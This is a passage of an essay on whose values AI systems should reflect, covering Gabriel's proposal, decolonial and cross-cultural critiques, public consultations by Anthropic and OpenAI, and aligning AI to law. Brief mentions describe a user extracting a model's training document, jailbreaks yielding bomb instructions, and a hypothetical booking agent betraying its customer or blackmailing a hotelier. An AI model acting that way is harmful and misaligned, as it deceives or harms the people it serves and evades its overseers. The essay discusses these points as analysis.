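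Tommie Shelby, whom Gabriel quotes on prejudiced officials, defended Rawls in a 2004 article and in a 2013 exchange with Mills. He argued that people need an idea of a just society to say which inequalities are unjust and what reform should aim at. He also argued that Rawls's principles would do a great deal to reduce racial disadvantage. Fair equality of opportunity, for example, would require a government to improve the prospects of Black children who are poor because of past discrimination. Shelby did not claim that this would put right every past wrong.

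Mills answered that the principle was designed for a society without such a history. A government could satisfy it by equalising children's prospects without admitting or compensating for what happened. In the hospital case, Shelby and Mills would probably both call the gap between 95 and 85 unjust, but they might disagree once the company had closed it. Shelby could say the assistant now meets the Rawlsian standard for opportunity, while Mills could say patients whose diagnoses were missed still have a claim.

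Gabriel's 2022 essay avoids some of this criticism because it begins with existing systems, including parole algorithms that extend racial bias and lenders that shut out whole groups. He says these cases also raise concerns about racial and historic injustice, which could be valid even if his own argument failed. But he applies Rawls's principles to these systems without adding a principle of repair, so the essay offers only part of a remedy for the injustice that concerned Mills.

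In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac look for this kind of domination between countries. They use the term *coloniality* for patterns of power that began under colonial rule and outlasted it. Their examples include poorly paid workers who label data for foreign companies, and Cambridge Analytica, which tried out its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, where data protection laws were weaker. They want developers in rich countries to learn from the communities they usually instruct. Their criticism suggests that fair principles are not enough while a few companies own the models and decide where to test them. Gabriel, who was a colleague of Mohamed and Isaac at DeepMind, cited their article in 2020 when he noted that some people thought domination was already occurring in AI.

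### Whether the shared ground is Western

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, when European states still ruled most of Africa. But delegates from outside the West helped to write it. Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" in the first article changed to "all human beings". Peng-chun Chang of China wanted the same article to include the Confucian idea of *ren*, or fellow feeling, which appears in English as "conscience". A norm's origin does not determine whether people elsewhere have reason to accept it, and matters more as a warning that some people may have had little say in it.

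The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor explained in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999) how people with different philosophies could agree on human rights. He separated three things that Western writers tend to combine: a norm of conduct, the legal form that protects it, and the philosophy that justifies it. He argued that a worldwide consensus needs only the norm. His examples included Thai Buddhist reformers whose commitment to non-violence led them to support human rights and democracy without adopting Western ideas about the individual. He hoped that people who agreed on norms would later come to understand one another's reasons.

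In Grace's case, the norm might be that nobody should receive treatment without regard for her own wishes. One country could protect it by giving patients a right of consent, and another by giving doctors and relatives a duty to consult them. The norm doesn't settle whether her sisters should hear the result. The Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) suggests why such questions are hard. A few "thin rights", such as freedom from slavery and genocide, have broad public agreement, and governments seldom appeal to culture to defend violating them. Cultures often disagree about the priority of other rights rather than their content. Most people probably value both a patient's privacy and her sisters' health, but disagree about which should come first.

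Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, thinks that developers should let the norms vary as well. In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that colonial rulers changed the beliefs of the people they governed, and that companies repeat this when they train models as if one morality were valid everywhere. He recommends openness in the models themselves, in the part society plays in shaping them, and in the kinds of knowledge that count. He draws on *viśeṣa-dharma*, the idea in Hindu philosophy that some duties depend on a person's particular circumstances. The assistant could then keep Grace's secret in one place and involve her sisters in another, under rules that people in each place had written.

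This would answer the objection that foreigners are choosing a family's morals for it. But Hindu tradition has assigned duties according to caste and sex, so someone would have to decide which local duties the assistant may enforce, by a standard that applies to more than one community. Varshney's proposal therefore works best with common limits of the kind Taylor was looking for. Taylor's consensus also has to be unforced. If one company supplies the only assistant a hospital can afford, the hospital's use of it does not show that anyone agrees with its rules.

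Wong gives another reason for common limits. He warns in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) that people with bad motives can use culture to escape ethical demands, by claiming that the local culture doesn't value privacy or that it favours state intervention. But he also criticises supporters of a human rights approach to AI for neglecting culture, and argues that they need to consider local values both when they work out what rights require and when they justify them. A health ministry that says its people don't care about privacy should therefore have to provide evidence, and patients should be able to dispute the claim.

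Gabriel conceded in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that developers could easily end up repeating a "Western centric, affluent view of ethics". He also thought that claims of a global consensus probably reflected the biases of those at the table. The survey of 84 ethics codes supports him, since it included none from an African or South American country. In his 2020 article, he also acknowledged that much of humanity would look first to religion for values, but he left religion off his list of candidates.

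He did suggest that impartial reasoning might have some acceptance across cultures, and might be more awkward for rich countries than for poor ones. If AI had to bring the greatest benefit to the world's poorest people, Western companies would have to change a great deal. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the proposal merely serves Western interests because it is liberal in origin, but Fan could still reject its idea of the person.

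### How far judgements about AI differ between countries

The largest body of evidence comes from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from website visitors in 233 countries and territories. Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. People in countries with greater economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing characters of high social status.

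These results suggest that people broadly agree on a few priorities but differ in how strongly they hold them. However, the participants had chosen to visit the website and were disproportionately young, educated men. The dilemmas also forced them to pick a side. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat the two sides equally, most wanted the car to ignore characteristics such as sex and social status. Some of the bias that troubled Gabriel may therefore come from the design of the game.

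Mengchen Dong and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 10,000 people for *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, asking about AI systems working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much each job needed qualities such as fairness and warmth, and how far AI could have them. Fear was highest on average in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, which does not match a simple division between the West and everyone else.

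In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) studied representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries. Participants' preferences among chatbot answers varied significantly more than the answers from 21 leading language models. Asking more people which answer they prefer may not help if all the available answers reflect a narrow range of values. Smart and colleagues add that even methods meant to accommodate many viewpoints tend to treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

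National averages can also exaggerate the importance of borders. Suppose 70 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another think the assistant should keep Grace's secret. A randomly chosen person from the first country and one from the second have a 54 per cent chance of disagreeing. For two people from the first country the chance is 42 per cent, and for two from the second it is 48 per cent. A separate rule for each country would still leave many people under a rule they reject.

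Surveys like these are most useful for finding out whether people in different countries now share any principles, which the harvesting game could not show because all its participants lived in the United Kingdom. They could also help the company estimate how many people in each country a test of reasonableness would exclude, but not whether it should exclude them. They can't establish where a shared norm came from or whether people accepted it freely.

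Opinion surveys provide much less evidence about the liberal idea of the person. Even if most people in every country put family before individual choice, Grace might still be entitled to decide, since majorities can be wrong, as Metz points out. Surveys are also a poor test of Mills's complaint, because people may get used to an unjust arrangement and report that they accept it. Hospital records would be better evidence if they showed whose results the assistant could not interpret and who later fell ill.

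## Who has the authority to choose, and what AI developers have done

Even if everyone agreed on what makes a procedure fair, somebody would still have to run it. At present that is usually the company that makes the AI system.

Suppose Marta is running for mayor of a town with 20,000 voters. She asks a chatbot to read what each voter has posted online and write each of them a different message. The company behind the chatbot has to decide whether the chatbot will help. The company could ask the public first, but it would choose whom to ask, write the question, and decide what to do with the answers.

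### Control of the procedure

Bashir, in *some notes on value alignment*, admires Gabriel's work but objects that he "largely brackets who controls the procedures" for finding fair principles. Bashir thinks Gabriel's ideas would work in real systems if the people in charge were fairly benign and wanted to do the right thing. He worries more about disputes between people whose basic commitments are incompatible. Such disputes have no neutral ground, so who runs the procedure matters even more.

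Marta's case shows how much influence the company has. If it asks 1,000 people whether the chatbot should "help candidates communicate with voters", perhaps 700 will say yes, but perhaps only 300 of the same people will agree that it should "use your posts to work out how to persuade you". The company could publish either result without falsifying any answers. It would then turn the result into a rule, train the chatbot on that rule, and interpret it in cases nobody had foreseen.

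The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a more general version of the objection in *Power and AI* (2022). He argues that people who use AI to exercise power over others have to justify what they use it for, how they use it, and their right to be the ones using it. The company might have a good reason to refuse Marta, such as protecting voters from manipulation, and might apply its rule openly and consistently, but that would not explain why a software company has the right to decide how candidates campaign in her town. Gabriel's tests for a good process mostly concern how a decision is made.

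Voters would also find it hard to check what the company had done. LaCroix borrows an analysis from economics, in which a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*. The principal may be unable to see what the agent does, to judge the agent's abilities beforehand, or to prove to a court what happened. LaCroix applies this to people who delegate tasks to AI systems, but it also fits a public that relies on a company. People who voted against tailored messages could not see whether the company had trained the chatbot to refuse requests for them. Even when the principal and agent want the same thing, missing information can lead the agent to act against the principal's wishes.

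Gabriel required that the process give no party an arbitrary advantage, which would rule out a slanted survey. But he didn't explain who should enforce this against the company running the survey. He has worked at DeepMind throughout, which doesn't count against his arguments but makes the omission more noticeable.

### What public justification requires of a company

Gabriel gives part of a reply in a 2022 essay, which suggests that when a technology affects people deeply enough, they have a right to a public justification and a chance to influence decisions. Gabriel argues that without this right, private actors would have too much control over the future, which fits badly with the idea that citizens are free and equal.

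On this view, the company could not justify helping Marta by saying that political campaigns are good customers. It would need a reason her opponents could also accept, for example that cheap tailored messages let poor candidates compete with rich ones.

It is less clear how much influence the public should have. A company could read people's comments and change nothing, or it could let people block a decision. Gabriel's "opportunity to influence decisions" lies somewhere between these. Voters can remove a government that ignores them, but they cannot remove a company's directors, and only those who subscribe to its chatbot can protest by cancelling.

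Gabriel's reply therefore shows that the company owes people a justification, but not that a good justification gives it the authority to decide. Some demands on private firms follow fairly directly from the right he describes. If most of a country uses a firm's chatbot, the firm should publish its rules before applying them, report which public proposals it rejected and why, and let outsiders check whether its models follow the rules. Demanding all this of a start-up with 300 customers would be excessive, as would requiring any company to hold a vote on how chatty its assistant should be.

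### The consultations of 2023

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project tested public input in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The researchers asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the country's mix of ages, incomes and regions, to help write a new constitution. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

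The software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. It then scored each statement, roughly, by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. A statement that 90 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small group accept has the support of 76 per cent of all participants but scores only 0.18. A statement that 60 per cent of each group accept scores 0.36. The method therefore favours principles that both groups can accept over those that only a majority likes, so it is closer to an overlapping consensus than an ordinary vote is.

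The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's and emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them as equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine kinds of social difference.

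In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude, its commercial model. It did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole. The researchers had also written the first statements for people to vote on, removed some of those that participants submitted, and reworded the successful ones for training. Some editing was unavoidable, since participants had submitted duplicates and remarks unrelated to AI, but they had no vote on the edits.

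That year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, but said at the outset that the results would not bind it, at least for now. One team, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed participants about the values behind their answers. Other participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. Most participants thought the result was fair, even when others did not judge their value the wisest. The grants produced prototypes, and OpenAI set up a team to turn such work into a way of shaping its models.

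### OpenAI's Model Spec and the public

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company compared these rules with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own languages.

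Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects and gave their reasons. OpenAI had selected the requests and generated the answers. One of its models also ranked the answers by applying the Spec, and on average participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

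The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from preferences the model learned in training rather than from public acceptance of the written rules.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into proposed rules, one using a researcher and the other an automated process. The researcher noticed things the automated process missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the researcher's method was too slow to use with a much larger group. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they supported the resulting proposals.

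Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the consultation with several improvements to the Spec's sections on safety limits and truthfulness in September 2025. The company had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to rules with more authority, so the public had the least influence over the "root" rules at the top of the hierarchy, which neither developers nor users can override.

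OpenAI had a good reason not to treat the rankings as final. Participants judged answers one at a time, while its reviewers also had to consider whether a permissive rule could lead to mass manipulation. Someone might find one of Marta's letters harmless but object on learning that she had sent 20,000, each aimed at a different voter's weaknesses. That is also a reason to tell participants about the risk and ask them again, but OpenAI weighed it on their behalf instead.

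OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec now has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company said that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to the company, its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

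The Spec is much more concrete than most of the ethics codes that Gabriel examined. For instance, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first asking for an ethical justification. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. People with different values are most likely to disagree about those cases.

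### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It lists "several Claude models" among its authors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls the document a crucial part of training.

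Parts of the constitution closely resemble Gabriel's proposal. Anthropic asks Claude, where feasible, to act in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, and to take seriously those who would object. It also mentions the golden rule and the veil of ignorance as useful aids to moral thinking. Two of Gabriel's three routes therefore appear in the document as advice to the model.

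However, Anthropic used neither route to decide what the document would contain. Its staff wrote most of it and took comments from reviewers. If Marta asks Claude for her letters, Claude may consider what her voters could accept, but the voters have not accepted anything. Anthropic's official processes also have the final say when those who direct Claude disagree about safety. Anthropic justifies this by its responsibility under current laws and norms for training and overseeing Claude, rather than by any special wisdom, and argues that it would be dangerous for a model to choose a different overseer for itself.

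That is a good reason for Claude not to choose its own overseer, but it does not show that Anthropic should write the values alone. A company can be legally responsible for a product and still have to follow standards that other people set, as drug manufacturers do.

The constitution relies more on the model's judgement than the Model Spec does. This helps in situations that no rule covers, but makes it harder for Marta or her opponents to predict what Claude will do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit the document.

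Anthropic published the text later than Gabriel's publicity condition would require, because people were already using Claude Opus 4.5 before the company officially released the model's principles. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, got the model to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and officially released the full constitution the following January.

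### Google, and how the texts compare

Google DeepMind's researchers have done much of the work on fair principles, but Google's published principles draw on little of it. In February 2025 Google revised its AI Principles, which also cover Google DeepMind. It promised human oversight and feedback to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This briefly appeals to Gabriel's first route. In the same revision, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Supporters could argue that democracies need AI for their defence. Even so, published principles give the public little security if the company can withdraw them whenever it likes.

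| | Fairness of the process | Inclusion | Concreteness | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment, 2023 | Scoring protected the smaller group, but researchers edited the statements | About 1,000 American adults | Short, general principles | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, with the 2025 consultation | OpenAI chose the requests and reviewed the proposals | About 1,000 readers of English in 19 countries | Detailed rules and examples | OpenAI |
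| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Anthropic wrote it and took comments | Staff, external reviewers and Claude models | A few fixed limits, otherwise judgement | Anthropic |
| Google's AI Principles, 2025 | Google wrote them | Google's staff | Broad commitments | Google |

None of these does well on all three tests in the table. The 2023 experiment combined people's views most fairly but had the least effect on a commercial product. The most detailed rules came from a process in which the company judged every proposal.

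Who took part in the consultations is a bigger problem than the number of participants, which was about 1,000. A random sample of that size can estimate a country's opinion to within about three percentage points. But about a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 per cent of the world's population, and nobody who could not read English took part. A larger sample chosen in the same way would have the same fault.

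### Why developers keep the decision

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for writing the rules inside the company. Nobody can keep in mind all of a model's behaviour, training and effects on the world, so dozens of employees have contributed text, and people from many departments approve the final version. The rules also have to change as the company finds faults and releases new products. OpenAI does not want its models to decide for themselves what is good for society, because training them to do so would make the company the judge of a very wide range of moral questions. It prefers to set a few firm limits and leave other choices to developers and users.

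The argument from expertise is strong for some decisions. If people discover a way to make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb, its developer has to stop this within hours, and a public assembly would be too slow to help. A company will also reasonably want control over behaviour for which a court could fine it. But Marta's request raises the question of how candidates should treat voters. Engineers have no special knowledge of this, and a public body could spend months on it without putting anyone in danger.

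OpenAI's wish not to judge morality is also hard to satisfy. If it lets users decide about tailored messages, Marta's 20,000 voters have no say in her decision. If it forbids the messages, it makes the decision itself. Either way, the company has settled whose choice counts, even though it began its 2025 report by stating that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

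OpenAI also lists maintaining its "license to operate" among its goals, next to empowering users and preventing serious harm. In part, this goal may just mean obeying the law and keeping the public's trust. But a voter who doesn't care whether OpenAI survives has no reason to accept a rule that exists only to protect the company. Gabriel's publicity condition would require a different justification for any such rule that governs an important public institution.

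### Leaving the choice to law and elected government

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, would start with the law. Boeglin argues that developers can use it to teach AI systems how to behave, because courts and legislatures have spent centuries working out how one person should act on behalf of another. Developers could train AI on the statutes and cases that record the results. Other writers have mostly treated law as a way to penalise AI systems for bad behaviour, a role Boeglin also accepts.

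His main example is a chatbot that books a hotel. The law on agents who act for others would require it to serve its customer, so it could not choose a worse room to earn its developer a higher commission. Contract law would help it interpret vague instructions. Criminal law would forbid it to blackmail the hotelier for a lower price, even if the customer would not mind. Similarly, the law on agents would require Marta's chatbot to work for her, while privacy and election law would limit what it could do with voters' posts.

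Boeglin argues that law is workable, legitimate, and something machines can learn. Its legitimacy matters most for the question of authority. If people in Marta's town dislike the rules on campaigning, they can elect representatives who promise to change them, but they have no comparable power over the Model Spec or Claude's constitution. Waldron's argument for voting supports the same conclusion.

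Boeglin also discusses likely objections, including that the law is flawed and that it is incomplete. Marta's letters show why incompleteness is a serious problem. At ten minutes per letter, a person would need about 83 working weeks to write 20,000 letters. Legislators had little reason to forbid something that no candidate for mayor could afford to do. A chatbot could write the letters in an afternoon, and if no law forbids it, an AI system that only follows the law will do it. The company therefore has to choose a rule until legislators act.

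Laws also differ in how much authority they have. Since 2023 China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the people who live under this rule had no free vote on it. A developer who followed local law everywhere would help impose a doctrine on citizens who reasonably reject it. Anyone who defends the law-first approach on grounds of legitimacy therefore needs a standard for which laws are legitimate. A natural one is whether the people subject to a law had a fair part in making it, which is close to the standard Gabriel proposes for AI.

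Gabriel seems to consider the two approaches compatible. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which he and Lazar wrote with Boeglin and others, brings together research on using law to align AI. Law could settle the questions that matter most to citizens, including how candidates may use AI in elections. Where no law applies, a public body independent of the companies could choose participants by lot, give them time and expert advice, and publish a rule. A company could depart from the rule in an emergency, but would have to explain why and submit to a review. Developers would keep control of training and of the many small choices that few others want to make.

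The companies would still have some power under this arrangement. They could lobby legislators, and they would know more about their models than any regulator. A large one could threaten to withdraw its chatbot from a small country whose rules it disliked. Small countries would have more leverage if they made such rules together, as members of the European Union do, although Marta's voters would then have less say in them.
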